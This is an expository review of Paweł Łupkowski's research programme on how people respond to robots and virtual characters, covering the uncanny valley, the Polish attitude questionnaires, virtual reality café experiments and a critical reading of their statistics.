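# Paweł Łupkowski's studies of how people respond to robots and artificial agents

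## The research programme and its measures

Paweł Łupkowski is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland, where he works in the Faculty of Psychology and Cognitive Science and has belonged to the Reasoning Research Group. Much of his writing concerns the logic of questions and the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a machine passes if it can hold a convincingly human typed conversation with a human judge. Łupkowski (2024), in *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim*, was still answering critics of that test. Since 2017 he has also studied the human side of such encounters by experiment and questionnaire, asking what people, mostly Polish students, feel and think when they face a robot or a humanlike virtual character. The main empirical papers are:

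- *Human-likeness Assessment for the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis* (2017), on judging how human a character looks
- *The Background Context Condition for the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis* (2019), with Rybka, Dziedzic and Włodarczyk
- *Attitude Towards Humanoid Robots and the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis* (2019), with Gierszewska, in which participants rated their comfort with 12 computer-rendered figures
- *The More You See Me the More You Like Me* (2020), with Filip Jański-Mały, on whether videos of robots soften attitudes
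- a 2020 questionnaire study of school pupils aged 11 to 15, with Aleksandra Wasielewska
- *The Importance of Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness for Uncanny Valley* (2023), with Jakub Dakowski and Dawid Ratajczyk, on whether beliefs about humans predict unease

Łupkowski also supervised two doctoral theses on the subject. One of them, Ratajczyk's *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (2025), includes an experiment that varied both a character's appearance and its attributed mind (whether participants believed an AI or another person was behind it).

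The studies test three explanations of why robots make people uneasy. The first is that the agent looks wrong or that people suspect it has an unsettling kind of mind. The second is that the unease depends on what viewers believe about human beings. If they think only humans have emotion and morality, a machine that appears to have them threatens that belief. The third is that people have seen too few robots. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the robot's looks cause the unease, designers can fix the problem. If viewers' beliefs cause it, people will keep reacting differently to the same robot however well it is built. If unfamiliarity causes it, the unease should fade without any redesign.

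### The uncanny valley

Masahiro Mori, a Japanese robotics professor, proposed the uncanny valley hypothesis in 1970. He suggested that people like robots, dolls and puppets more as they look more human, until the resemblance is nearly perfect and small flaws make liking drop sharply. Liking rises again for figures that closely resemble real humans, and the valley is the dip in between. Mori's example was a prosthetic hand that someone shakes believing it is a living one, and he guessed that movement would strengthen the effect. He ran no experiments to test these ideas, and there was little experimental research on them until the mid-2000s.

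The results are hard to compare partly because researchers disagree about what drops in the uncanny valley. Mori called it *shinwakan*, a word with no direct English equivalent. Translators have tried "familiarity" and "affinity", and Ratajczyk documents that experimenters have instead measured warmth, pleasantness, creepiness and acceptance, among other things. Łupkowski's group has also changed its measure. In its 2019 papers, it measured comfort level, a self-report of how at ease a person feels with a character. In its later virtual reality experiments, it measured eeriness, the sense that a character is frightening, repulsive, strange or disturbing, and in one of them it also measured likability.

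These outcomes can vary independently. A film monster can be both eerie and likable, and a person can feel uneasy beside a machine because it is big and heavy, without finding it uncanny. Ratajczyk found some evidence of this in 224,544 YouTube comments on videos of 33 real robots. Words for eeriness varied with how human a robot looked, but words for pleasantness and attractiveness did not. Finding no valley in comfort ratings therefore does not rule out a valley in eeriness, and the group's 2019 results are hard to compare directly with its results from 2023 onwards.

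The other axis, human likeness, also poses a problem, because an agent can resemble a person in body, behaviour or mind, and people readily infer one from another. Explanations of the uncanny valley divide along similar lines. Some researchers attribute it to perception. They point to lifelike skin around artificial eyes, figures that fit neither the category "human" nor "machine", or facial features in slightly wrong positions, which disrupt how people take in a face as a whole. Others attribute it to people's perception of minds in machines. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner distinguished agency, the capacity to act and exert self-control, from experience, the capacity to feel, and argued in 2012 that machines unsettle people when they seem to have experience.

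### The questionnaires

The group measures attitudes and beliefs with scales that other people built. Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda and Tomohiro Suzuki created the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) in Japan in 2004 to measure what might discourage people from interacting with robots. The original had 14 statements in three subscales, which covered interaction with robots, their social influence and emotions in interaction. A team in Warsaw and at the University of Algarve in Portugal produced the Polish version, NARS-PL, which Łupkowski used.

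In *Polish Version of the Negative Attitude Toward Robots Scale (NARS-PL)* (2015), Pochwatko, Giger and colleagues translated the English questionnaire and gave it online to 213 people, 49 of them professionals, mainly robotics engineers. Each participant first watched a short film in which one of three robots introduced itself: the wheeled Care-O-bot, Honda's small walking ASIMO, or Actroid, which looks like a young woman. All three had the same recorded female voice. Participants then rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

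The team ran a factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and it did not reproduce the Japanese structure. One of three factors consisted of a single statement, that robots will dominate society in the future. The team dropped it, together with "The word 'robot' means nothing to me", and the remaining 12 statements fell into two groups that accounted for 55% of the variance in answers. An earlier Portuguese validation had also found two subscales. Among the 164 non-professionals, internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha (maximum 1), was .84 for one subscale and .79 for the other. Both values are above the .60 that the team accepted for research but below the .85 they wanted for diagnosing individuals.

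The NATIR subscale, which measures negative attitudes toward interacting with robots, has the higher figure. Four of its six statements concern nervousness or unease. Respondents imagine feeling uneasy in a job that requires them to use robots, nervous while operating one in front of other people, or odd while talking with one ("paranoid" in the English version, a milder word in the Polish). The most direct statement is "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot." The other two express worries that something bad might come of depending on robots too much and that robots might be a bad influence on children.

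NARHT, the other subscale, covers robots that display human traits. A typical statement is "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions." Respondents also consider whether something bad might happen if robots came to life, and whether they would hate the idea of robots or artificial intelligences making judgments. Three statements are positive about robots and are therefore reverse-scored: making friends with a robot that had emotions, feeling comforted in the company of such robots, and feeling relaxed while talking with robots. It is not quite clear which subscale the statement about relaxed conversation belongs to. Pochwatko and colleagues write that the Polish and Portuguese subscales contain the same statements, which gives six in each subscale, but their table of loadings lists this one under NATIR, which gives seven in NATIR and five in NARHT. Łupkowski's group uses a six-item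 NATIR.

Respondents rate each of the six NATIR statements from 1 to 7, so totals range from 6 to 42, with a midpoint of 24. Higher totals mean a more negative attitude. Someone who answers 2 to four statements and 5 to the other two scores 18, which is fairly relaxed overall, with two definite reservations. A fall of three points between two sittings could be an average of half a point per statement or a change from 5 to 2 on a single statement.

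The third measure is belief in human nature uniqueness (BHNU), which Nuno Piçarra developed in Portugal and the NARS-PL team translated. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues later tested the scale in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants (*Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, 2024). It has six statements, all about what robots will be like however sophisticated they become. Two of them are "a robot will never have consciousness" and "a robot will never have morality". Three others are that a robot will never feel the emotions a human feels, use language the way a human does, or count as a human being. The remaining statement is that a robot will always be a mechanical imitation.

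The scale's name is a little broader than its items. None of them compares humans with animals, and Giger and colleagues describe the scale more narrowly, as a measure of the tendency to deny robots the hallmarks of humanness. A respondent might agree with all six items because they believe human nature is sacred, or because of a technical opinion about what machines can do, and would get the same score either way.

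In the 2015 paper, Pochwatko and colleagues report negative correlations between BHNU and both subscales, −.39 for NATIR and −.48 for NARHT. These would mean that people who believe more strongly in human uniqueness have less negative attitudes toward robots. Yet the team describe the results as consistent with their theory, which predicts the opposite. The attitude scores were most likely reversed in that analysis. Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, used the same Polish scales and found positive correlations of .47 and .49, so the relationship should be treated as positive.

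### What the group has learned about attitudes

Wasielewska and Łupkowski (2021), in *Nieoczywiste relacje z technologią* ("Not So Obvious Relations with Technology"), review the wider literature. Following the Polish sociologist Stefan Nowak, they define an attitude toward an object as a set of fairly lasting dispositions to evaluate it and respond to it emotionally, possibly together with lasting beliefs about it and dispositions to behave toward it in certain ways. An attitude toward robots can therefore have cognitive, affective and behavioural parts. They group the influences on it into those belonging to the human (sex, age, education, nationality, religiousness, BHNU), the robot (its look and purpose) and the interaction between them (such as having met, built or helped to design a robot).

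Their firmest conclusion is that men hold less negative attitudes toward interacting with robots than women do. This difference appears in Japanese, Portuguese and Polish samples, and among the 11-to-15-year-old pupils in their own 2020 study. They suggest from that study that the difference does not depend on age, but one study of a single age group is weak evidence for this. Stronger belief in human uniqueness and greater religiousness go with more negative attitudes, and contact with robots, real or on screen, goes with less negative ones. Attitudes also vary by nationality, but not in line with the number of robots in a country. In one comparison using NARS, Japanese respondents were more negative about interaction than Americans. The findings on age and education conflict or are too few to support a conclusion.

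The evidence on appearance is mixed. People tend to see more humanlike robots as friendlier and more intelligent, but participants in one experiment, who built a robot from Lego and then played a game with it, preferred the car-shaped version's personality to the humanoid's. Wasielewska and Łupkowski suggest that people want a robot to suit its job. Participants in an older study preferred a humanlike machine as a museum guide and a more mechanical one as a soldier or customs inspector.

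They also complain, with good reason, that researchers often leave "attitude toward robots" undefined and use such different tools that their results are hard to compare. But their own classification is questionable, because they place most NARS items in the cognitive part of an attitude, whereas most of the NATIR items measure how nervous, uneasy or strange people expect to feel.

A forecast also depends on what kind of robot the person has in mind. For *Perspektywa człowieka w interakcjach z robotami społecznymi* ("The Human Perspective in Interactions with Social Robots"), the other thesis that Łupkowski supervised, Wasielewska (2025) asked 31 Poles what they understood by "robot" and "social robot". Researchers use the second term for robots that communicate and interact socially with people. About 80% said they certainly or probably knew what a robot was, but 65% said they definitely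 did not know what a social robot was. When asked for examples of robots, a quarter of those who gave a usable answer named the *robot kuchenny* (Polish for "food processor"), and others named a washing machine, a calculator and the Terminator. More than half said they had never seen a robot in any form.

Wasielewska acknowledges that 31 people is a very small sample, but a survey of 1,052 Poles in October 2023 by the research centre IDEAS NCBR and SWPS University found similar results. In that survey, 68% counted a machine resembling a human as a robot and 58% counted a food processor. This matters for NATIR because its statements refer to a "robot" without specifying the kind. A person who is calm about standing in front of a robot may be thinking of an android or a kitchen appliance, and the total score does not distinguish between them.

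Wasielewska also adapted three newer questionnaires into Polish, covering general attitudes toward robots, evaluations of a particular robot, and interest in science fiction. All three had good statistical properties in a validation sample of 203 people. In the main study, 318 people answered questionnaires before and after a film of Aibo, a robot dog, or Atlas, a powerful humanoid, or with no film. Participants evaluated the two robots clearly differently, but their general attitudes toward robots did not shift. General attitudes may be stable, or a general questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect a film's effect. The study cannot show which explanation is right, and Wasielewska herself questions whether such questionnaires are adequate.

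### What the scales leave out

All of these instruments rely on self-report. They do not measure whether a person approaches a robot, follows its advice or leaves a relative in its care, and a declared attitude is a weak guide to such behaviour when the respondent has never met a robot. They also do not measure trust. Someone can be relaxed beside a machine and still not believe what it says, and NATIR has no item that would detect this.

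Only one of the 12 statements in NARS-PL mentions artificial intelligence in general, the NARHT statement about machines making judgments. How far the results apply to AI therefore has to be tested, and Juranek and Pochwatko provide the most direct Polish evidence. Both work at the Institute of Psychology of the Polish Academy of Sciences in Warsaw, independently of Łupkowski's group, and Pochwatko led the NARS-PL adaptation. They translated the ATTARI-12, a 12-item scale of what people think and feel about AI and how they are inclined to act toward it, and gave it to 332 people alongside the robot scales.

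A favourable attitude toward AI correlated at −.72 with NATIR, −.56 with NARHT and −.27 with BHNU. Squaring these correlations shows that attitude toward AI shares about half its variance with NATIR, just under a third with NARHT and only 7% with BHNU. People who dread dealing with robots tend to dislike AI as well. The belief that no robot could ever be conscious or moral is only weakly related to a person's view of AI, perhaps because, as Juranek and Pochwatko suggest, AI is a vaguer category than humanoid robots and is already part of everyday applications that do not resemble humans.

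The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. On the panel that supplied most of the volunteers, 42% failed a simple attention check. Exclusions left the sample below the minimum of 360 the researchers had set in advance, and participants answered more than 50 questions in under seven minutes on average. Careless answers add noise, while completing every scale in one sitting tends to inflate correlations. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between −.72 and −.27.

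## Does unease come from how an agent looks or from the mind attributed to it?

People who meet a humanlike machine react both to its appearance and to the mind they believe it has. In ordinary encounters the two are hard to separate, because people infer minds from faces. An experimenter can separate them by changing either a character's body or what people believe about who controls it, while keeping the other the same. Łupkowski's group made both comparisons in a single experiment, after three smaller studies that dealt only with appearance.

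### The case for appearance

On one perceptual account, unease comes from ambiguity about whether a figure is a person or a thing. Early experiments that blended human and robot faces in small steps seemed to support the idea, but later results conflict. According to Ratajczyk's summary of the evidence, people do sort characters into categories, but there is little sign that they dislike characters for being hard to sort. The idea still has defenders, who now argue about its details. Yamada and Sasaki (2025), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon*, reply to a proposal that unease comes from failing to categorise a figure at all, rather than from finding it difficult to categorise. They think the two accounts are compatible.

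A rival account is that unease comes from mismatched features. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tested this against the ambiguity account by having 548 people categorise and rate humans, animals and objects. Making the features less consistent in their realism increased the uncanny valley effect, but making the category less certain did not.

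How a face looks also depends on the spacing and arrangement of its parts. If someone turns the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph of a face, it looks grotesque, but this largely disappears when the whole photograph is inverted. This "Thatcher effect" is good evidence for the perceptual explanation, since turning the photograph over doesn't change what viewers think the person in it can feel. Ratajczyk also cites a 2021 comparison by Diel and MacDorman in which disrupted arrangement predicted eeriness better than ambiguity or mismatch.

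### The case for an attributed mind

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, based their claim about machines that seem to feel on several experiments, which Schein and Gray (2015) summarise in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*. Participants who found a humanlike robot more unsettling than a mechanical one also thought it more able to feel, and this difference statistically accounted for their unease. Because that result could not show whether the unease or the perceived ability to feel came first, the researchers then varied only the description of a mechanical-looking machine. People rated a robot that supposedly felt hunger and fear as more unnerving than either an ordinary computer or one capable of planning and self-control.

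Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, found the same ordering in online experiments with short written descriptions. A robot that could feel was eerier than one that could plan and control itself, and a robot that was only a tool was the least eerie. Mental capacities other than feeling also matter. *Mind reading machines* reported two preregistered experiments, with 335 and 536 people, in which robots that could detect thoughts were eerier than robots that could detect emotions.

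Written descriptions leave readers to imagine the machine's body, which is a weakness when testing whether bodies matter. Ratajczyk and colleagues suggest that Gray and Wegner's participants may have reacted to a clash between their mental picture of a machine and the description they were given.

Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler avoided this problem in 2017 by showing people an actual scene. Their 92 participants entered a virtual reality chat program and watched two digital characters have an emotional, empathic conversation. Everyone saw the same recording, and Stein and Ohler changed only whether they said that humans or computers controlled the characters, and whether they said that the characters followed a script or acted on their own. Participants found the characters eeriest when they believed they were watching autonomous AIs. Ratings of human-likeness and attractiveness did not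 differ significantly between the groups. This is the best evidence for the mind view, because the characters' looks cannot explain the difference in eeriness.

Looks may still matter. Schein and Gray also found that a human character without eyes was more uncanny than one missing other facial features, partly because people thought it less able to feel. The missing eyes may therefore cause unease by changing the mind people attribute to the character.

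### Early studies with computer-generated characters

Łupkowski's group began with the more basic question of how to tell how human a character looks. In the 2017 human-likeness paper, participants rated computer-generated models and, in a second study, picked the most typical model for each category. The group concluded that uncanny valley researchers should measure human-likeness in every study, so in their next experiment they ordered the characters by participants' own ratings.

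That experiment, the background-context study, appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2019. It started from the roboticist David Hanson's claim that a well-designed humanoid in a relevant environment will not cause a negative reaction. The team showed 12 models to 64 cognitive science students. Half the students saw the models in an empty grey room, and the other half saw them in fitting scenes: robots in a factory, androids in science-fiction scenery, cartoon figures against a cartoon backdrop and humans in a city.

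Comfort differed significantly for only one model, a robot resembling the battle machines of science-fiction games. Students typically rated it "uncomfortable" in the empty room and "neutral" in its proper setting. Emotional reactions also differed for only one model, another robot, but in the opposite direction, as it provoked anxiety in its proper setting. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so two results in opposite directions are very weak evidence that background matters. But with groups of 32, the study could reliably detect only large differences and could have missed a modest effect.

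The team also reported a valley, where one animated character was less comfortable to look at and harder to judge than its neighbours on the human-likeness scale. But this finding rests on the median ratings 32 people gave a single character, and the team thought the likelier cause was unsuitable lighting that made it glow. People were least comfortable looking at the battle robot, which was clearly not human.

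In another 2019 study, 33 people viewed 12 robots, androids, animated figures and humans while the researchers recorded response times and electrodermal activity, the changes in skin conductance that accompany arousal. Arousal fell as human-likeness rose. It was also higher when people took longer to judge how human a character was, which the researchers took as support for the ambiguity account. That interpretation is open to doubt because arousal caused by ambiguity should peak for figures near the boundary between human and machine, whereas a steady fall would make the most mechanical figures the most arousing. Slow judgements may also produce arousal simply because they take effort.

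Comfort and arousal were not significantly related. The team concluded that uncanny valley studies need physiological measures, but the result could equally mean that skin conductance does not measure discomfort.

### "Matter Over Mind"

Unlike these studies, *Matter Over Mind*, published in March 2026 and included in Ratajczyk's thesis, varied what people believed about the character. Ratajczyk, Monika Żyła, Piotr Jaworski and Łupkowski gave a character either a robot's or a human's appearance, and told some participants that an AI controlled it and others that another participant did. This made four groups, and each person met only one character.

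The robot had a humanoid body but no facial features, only a red light that flickered when it spoke. The team chose it because earlier research suggested that moderately humanlike robots are especially likely to seem uncanny. People had also found this robot eerie in the group's 2023 virtual café study. The human character was realistic and moved its lips in time with its speech. Both sat in a virtual café, made the same slight movements and turned their heads toward the participant.

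Participants wore a virtual reality headset and played 20 questions aloud, with animals as the category. The character always went first and guessed "ladybird" after 14 questions. The participant then had to guess "kangaroo". In every condition, a hidden experimenter chose the replies from 46 recordings by an actor with a deliberately flat delivery. The experimenter did not know what the participant had been told. The game took seven minutes on average.

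Participants in the AI groups read a mock newspaper article saying that artificial characters "show a surprising level of empathy", and the experimenter told them that AI systems could recognise emotions in speech. Participants in the other groups overheard a staged conversation with a fictional colleague supposedly running the study in another laboratory. Everyone chose an avatar and was told that software would alter their voice to match it, which gave them a reason to accept an artificial-sounding human opponent. In all four groups, the character made remarks that implied feelings, such as being glad it had managed.

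Of the 127 participants, 116 remained in the analysis, with an average age of about 27. The team excluded six because of lost data, technical faults or disruptions, and five because they had been told they were playing another person but were convinced they were not.

To measure eeriness, the team asked participants to rate the character on four adjectives, each from 1 to 4, and added up the ratings. They measured likability the same way, using "friendly", "likable", "nice" and "pleasant". A separate score for behavioural realism measured how lifelike the character's gestures, posture and facial expressions seemed.

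The table gives the main results. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if there were no real effect. Partial eta squared (η²), shown for significant results, measures effect size. The last column gives the test of whether the effect of the agent's appearance depended on the mind attributed to it.

| Outcome | Look | Attributed mind | Look and mind combined |
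|---|---|---|---|
| Eeriness | F = 3.95, p = .049, η² = .034 | F = 0.93, p = .337 | F = 1.07, p = .304 |
| Likability | F = 0.80, p = .373 | F = 1.26, p = .264 | F = 6.05, p = .015, η² = .051 |
| Behavioural realism | F = 0.07, p = .790 | F = 0.02, p = .882 | F = 5.88, p = .017, η² = .050 |
| Human-likeness | F = 58.39, p < .001, η² = .34 | F = 1.82, p = .180 | F = 2.99, p = .087 |
| Heart rate | F = 0.79, p = .377 | F = 7.05, p = .009, η² = .062 | F = 0.02, p = .893 |
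| Skin response to speech | F = 12.13, p < .001, η² = .020 | F = 4.18, p = .041, η² = .007 | F = 7.76, p = .006, η² = .013 |

The robot was eerier than the human figure, regardless of who was supposed to be behind it. In a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable could explain the effect of another, the robot's lower human-likeness accounted for about 0.8 points of extra eeriness on a scale from 4 to 16.

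Likability, by contrast, did not depend on look or attributed mind alone. People preferred characters whose look and mind matched (a robot run by an AI or a human figure run by a person), and they also found these characters' behaviour more realistic. On a scale from −8 to 8, the robot averaged 0.0 when presented as an AI and −1.5 as a user, while the human figure averaged 0.1 as a user and −1.9 as an AI. The movements were the same in each pair, so participants were judging them against what they expected of that kind of opponent. A second mediation analysis was consistent with a match raising behavioural realism, which then raises likability.

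The chain is plausible, but less secure than the experimental design might suggest. The team manipulated look and belief but only measured realism and likability, using a questionnaire after the game, so people who liked their opponent may have judged its behaviour more generously. Follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two of the four groups on either measure. Ratajczyk and colleagues do cite some outside support, an online chat experiment by Go and Sundar (2019) in which people responded less favourably to a chatbot with a very human picture and to a supposed human with a non-human one.

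### Does the conclusion hold?

Ratajczyk and colleagues conclude that visual features matter more for the uncanny valley effect than the type of mind people attribute to a character, but their data support only a weaker claim.

With about 58 people on each side of a comparison, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, roughly half a standard deviation. The observed effect of look was about 0.37 standard deviations and that of attributed mind about 0.18, each with a margin of error of about 0.37. The result for mind is therefore consistent with either no effect or a small one. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with the same reliability would take nearly 800 participants.

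These results also don't show that look matters more than mind, even though only the result for look was significant. The margins of error on the two estimates overlap heavily, and the result for look only just passed the threshold for significance. The team had predicted its direction, which counts in its favour, but it comes from one of 30 such tests in the paper, and the team reports no correction for running so many.

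Low eeriness made any effect harder to find. In a summary of the grant that funded the work, Ratajczyk expected the closeness of characters in virtual reality to strengthen the uncanny valley effect, but all four groups tended to find their opponent more likable than eerie. The team suspect that their volunteers, who had answered an advertisement for a virtual reality study, were unusually keen on new technology. Guessing animals is also less intimate than the empathic conversation that Stein and Ohler's participants watched, and a machine that plays a parlour game well may not seem to have much of an inner life.

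A bigger problem with using the result against Gray and Wegner is that they claim machines disturb people when they seem to *feel*, which the study did not test directly. A test would compare an AI that people think can feel with one they think cannot. *Matter Over Mind* had no unfeeling AI, and the team did not ask participants how much feeling they attributed to the character. Some people in the AI groups may have dismissed the newspaper article as hype. The team tested whether it matters that an AI, rather than a person, is supposed to be in control, so their statement that cues about the ability to feel do not increase eeriness goes beyond what they tested.

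People's hearts beat faster when they thought they were playing another person, which suggests that this belief affected them. The reason is probably, as the team argue, that competing against a human is more engaging. So the deception changed how involved people were, but not, detectably, how eerie they found their opponent.

The study's evidence about appearance is also limited, because it used only one robot and one human figure, too few to trace a valley. The human figure averaged 3.7 out of 5 for human-likeness and the robot 2.4, yet the human figure was less eerie, which is not what one would expect from Mori's original curve. To explain this, the team cite a 2022 proposal by Kim and colleagues that there are two valleys, one of them for moderately humanlike robots with reduced faces. That may be right, but the robot's missing face alone could explain why it was eerier.

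If the face is responsible, appearance and mind become harder to separate as explanations. The team favors the explanation that people could not read emotions from the robot and so had trouble attributing a mind to it. On that account, appearance causes eeriness by affecting how people perceive the robot's mind. Information about who was in control did not matter, but it is only one of the ways people form an impression of a mind, and perhaps a weak one when they can see the robot's face or its lack of one.

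### The conflict in the skin data

In the 2019 study, arousal fell as human-likeness rose. This appears to contradict *Matter Over Mind*, in which the human-looking character produced the stronger skin response.

In the later study, the groups differed only in the few seconds after the character spoke. Over the whole conversation, none of the three skin measures differed between them. Follow-up tests showed that people who met a human figure and believed it was another person responded more strongly than each of the other three groups. Those three did not differ from one another, so the human-looking AI did not draw a reliably stronger response than the robot-looking AI. The apparent presence of a person seems to have raised arousal, more than human appearance as such.

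The statistics also overstate the evidence. The analysis treated about 610 responses from 112 people as independent, as its 606 error degrees of freedom show. But responses from the same person tend to be similar, because some people's skin reacts more than others', so the study contains less information than 610 independent responses would. For example, if responses from the same person correlated at .3, the F values would shrink by a factor of about 2.4. The effect of look would remain significant, with an F of about 5, but the effect of attributed mind and the combined effect would not. A model that accounted for repeated measurements from each person would settle which effects are significant.

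The tasks were also very different. In 2019 each person judged how human a range of characters were, without being told a story about who controlled them. In the later study each person talked to one character that replied. Arousal in the earlier task could reflect the effort of judging or the look of a particular robot, while arousal in the later one could reflect the social effect of being spoken to. Ratajczyk and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Kiilavuori and colleagues in which eye contact with a human produced a stronger skin response than eye contact with a humanoid robot, which fits the social explanation.

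Neither result measures eeriness well. The team first reasoned that an uncanny character should raise skin conductance and heart rate. When the eerier robot drew the weaker skin response, they took this as a sign that people had trouble reading its emotions. If both stronger and weaker arousal count as evidence of uncanniness, skin conductance alone cannot test the explanation. To find out whether the two studies conflict, the group could have the 2019 characters speak to people in the café, tell everyone the same thing about who controls the characters, and ask after each meeting how eerie the character was and how much it seemed to feel.

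## Does unease depend on believing that humans are unique?

In *Matter Over Mind*, the character's appearance accounted for only about 3% of the variation in eeriness. Most of the variation was among people who had met the same character and heard the same story about it. Some of that variation is noise, but some may come from what people already believed about humans and machines. Łupkowski's group tested the hypothesis that people who believe only humans can have consciousness, emotion and morality find humanlike machines more threatening, and therefore more unsettling.

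### Why the belief might matter

The argument starts from psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have an underlying nature that makes them what they are. People also think this way about social groups, and assume that members of a group share such a nature despite their surface differences. Someone who thinks of humanity this way will see a machine with apparent emotions or a conscience as crossing a line that nothing should be able to cross. Psychologists call the resulting worry identity threat, and distinguish it from a "realistic" threat to jobs, resources or safety.

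Giger and colleagues review several experiments on identity threat. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten found in two studies that people thought robots that looked more human did more damage to human identity. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people a video of robots and described the robots either as able to refuse human commands or as having no autonomy. The robots described as able to refuse commands provoked more identity threat. In an experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, a lifelike android was more threatening than the small robot NAO, but only to participants who had heard that robots could outperform humans.

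All these experiments varied the robot, whereas the BHNU scale measures a difference between viewers.

Łupkowski and Jański-Mały connect this belief in passing with two objections that Turing answered in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. The "theological" objection is that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to humans but not to machines. The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. Turing suspected that the two were related, and that the theological argument was popular because people like to feel superior to the rest of creation.

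The comparison is useful because it separates a belief about what machines can do from a wish that they could not do it. BHNU measures only the belief, while the threat account depends on the wish. A person who is certain that no robot will ever feel anything might see even the most lifelike android as a puppet. If Gray and Wegner are right that machines disturb people by seeming to feel, firm disbelief in robot feelings could even make people calmer.

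The essentialist prediction therefore also requires that a robot can *seem* to have a mind even to someone who is sure it has none, so that what the person sees clashes with what they believe. This is plausible, but it means that a high BHNU score could go with either more or less unease.

### What the group found

In *Attitude Towards Humanoid Robots and the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis*, Łupkowski and Marta Gierszewska compared people's scores on BHNU and NARHT, the scale of negative attitudes toward robots with human traits, to how comfortable they felt with 12 computer-rendered humanoids. Neither scale was significantly related to an uncanny valley, but both correlated with how much stress people expected to feel when interacting with a robot.

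The correlation with NARHT is not very surprising, since several NARHT statements are about unease around robots. BHNU contains nothing about the respondent's own feelings, so its correlation with stress is more informative. This correlation is also consistent with the group's 2020 study, in which BHNU correlated at 0.36 with negative attitudes toward interacting with robots.

Four years later, Ratajczyk, Jakub Dakowski and Łupkowski tried again, this time measuring eeriness. They seated 94 people in a virtual café, half using a headset and half an ordinary monitor. Four characters, representing a robot, an android, an animated figure and a human, came in one at a time in random order. Each waved, waited while the participant rated its human-likeness and eeriness, and left. All four had identical movements. Participants then filled in the BHNU scale and a questionnaire on how immersed they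 had felt.

The android, Ybot, was the faceless robot that the group later reused in *Matter Over Mind*. It was the eeriest of the four figures, followed by the plainer robot. The animated figure (AJ) and the human figure (Brian) were less eerie than either robot and did not differ significantly from each other.

The table shows how eeriness correlated with BHNU and with immersion. The coefficients are Spearman correlations, which compare people's rank order on two measures. The team corrected the p values for four comparisons.

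| Character, from least to most humanlike | Correlation of eeriness with BHNU | Correlation of eeriness with immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.12 (p = .327) | 0.11 (p = .618) |
| Ybot | 0.30 (p = .015) | 0.23 (p = .118) |
| AJ | −0.16 (p = .225) | 0.01 (p = .900) |
| Brian | 0.01 (p = .938) | 0.06 (p = .722) |

Only the correlation between BHNU and Ybot's eeriness was significant. Display type made no significant difference to eeriness or human-likeness, even though the headset was clearly more immersive. That counts somewhat against Mori's idea that uncanniness protects people from nearby dangers, since the headset placed the character directly in front of participants. But with 47 people in each condition, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences (about 0.6 standard deviations) for any one character. Knowing about the uncanny valley made no significant difference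 either, although only 22 participants said they knew of it.

### How much a correlation of 0.30 explains

A correlation of 0.30 means that BHNU accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ranks of people's eeriness ratings for Ybot. The team also split the participants at the median BHNU score. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the higher half found Ybot eerier than a randomly chosen person from the lower half about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. If the belief made no difference, the figure would be 50%. The tendency is real, but BHNU is a poor predictor of any individual's response, and with 94 people the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to nearly 0.5.

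Ratajczyk and colleagues conclude that believing in human uniqueness matters only for the eeriest character, but they don't report the test needed to show this, which is whether the four correlations differ from one another. Ybot's correlation of 0.30 is probably different from those for AJ and Brian. It is not clearly different from the plain robot's 0.12, because that difference would be significant only if people's eeriness ratings of the two robots correlated at about 0.6 or more. The data therefore also fit a simpler reading, that people who believe in human uniqueness find robots in general somewhat eerier than other people do, but don't find human-looking figures any eerier.

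The comparison with immersion has the same problem. Ratajczyk writes in the thesis that beliefs, rather than immersion or familiarity with the concept, mainly shape the uncanny response. But immersion correlated with Ybot's eeriness at 0.23, and the sample is too small to distinguish this from 0.30.

The team acknowledge that the correlation also cannot show that the belief causes the unease. Religious people tend to score higher on BHNU, and so do women. In one of the Portuguese samples studied by Giger and colleagues, women averaged 5.2 out of 7 and men 4.6. If women also found Ybot eerier, gender alone would produce some correlation, and the café paper reports no analysis that adjusts for gender. Participants also answered the BHNU items a few minutes after meeting two robots, and someone who had just been unsettled by Ybot may have been more willing to agree that a robot will never have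 morality.

The team also did not ask whether anyone felt threatened. The proposed explanation is that the belief leads to identity threat, which then leads to eeriness, but they measured only the belief and the eeriness. An experiment could test the role of threat by first giving people arguments for or against machine consciousness, then measuring threat and eeriness separately.

### Why the two studies may disagree

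The 2023 paper does not cite the 2019 study, although Łupkowski co-wrote both, so readers of the later paper do not learn that the group had already looked for this relationship and not found it.

One possible reason the results differ is that the measured outcome changed from comfort to eeriness. If belief in human uniqueness affects people's sense that something is wrong with a figure more than it affects their comfort around it, the effect would appear only in the eeriness ratings.

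The two studies also differed in their statistical analysis. Łupkowski and Gierszewska looked for a link between the scales and the uncanny valley across 12 figures, while the café team tested each character separately. A link confined to one kind of robot is easy to miss in a broader analysis. Even in the café data, BHNU would probably have correlated at only about 0.1 with each person's average eeriness rating for all four characters.

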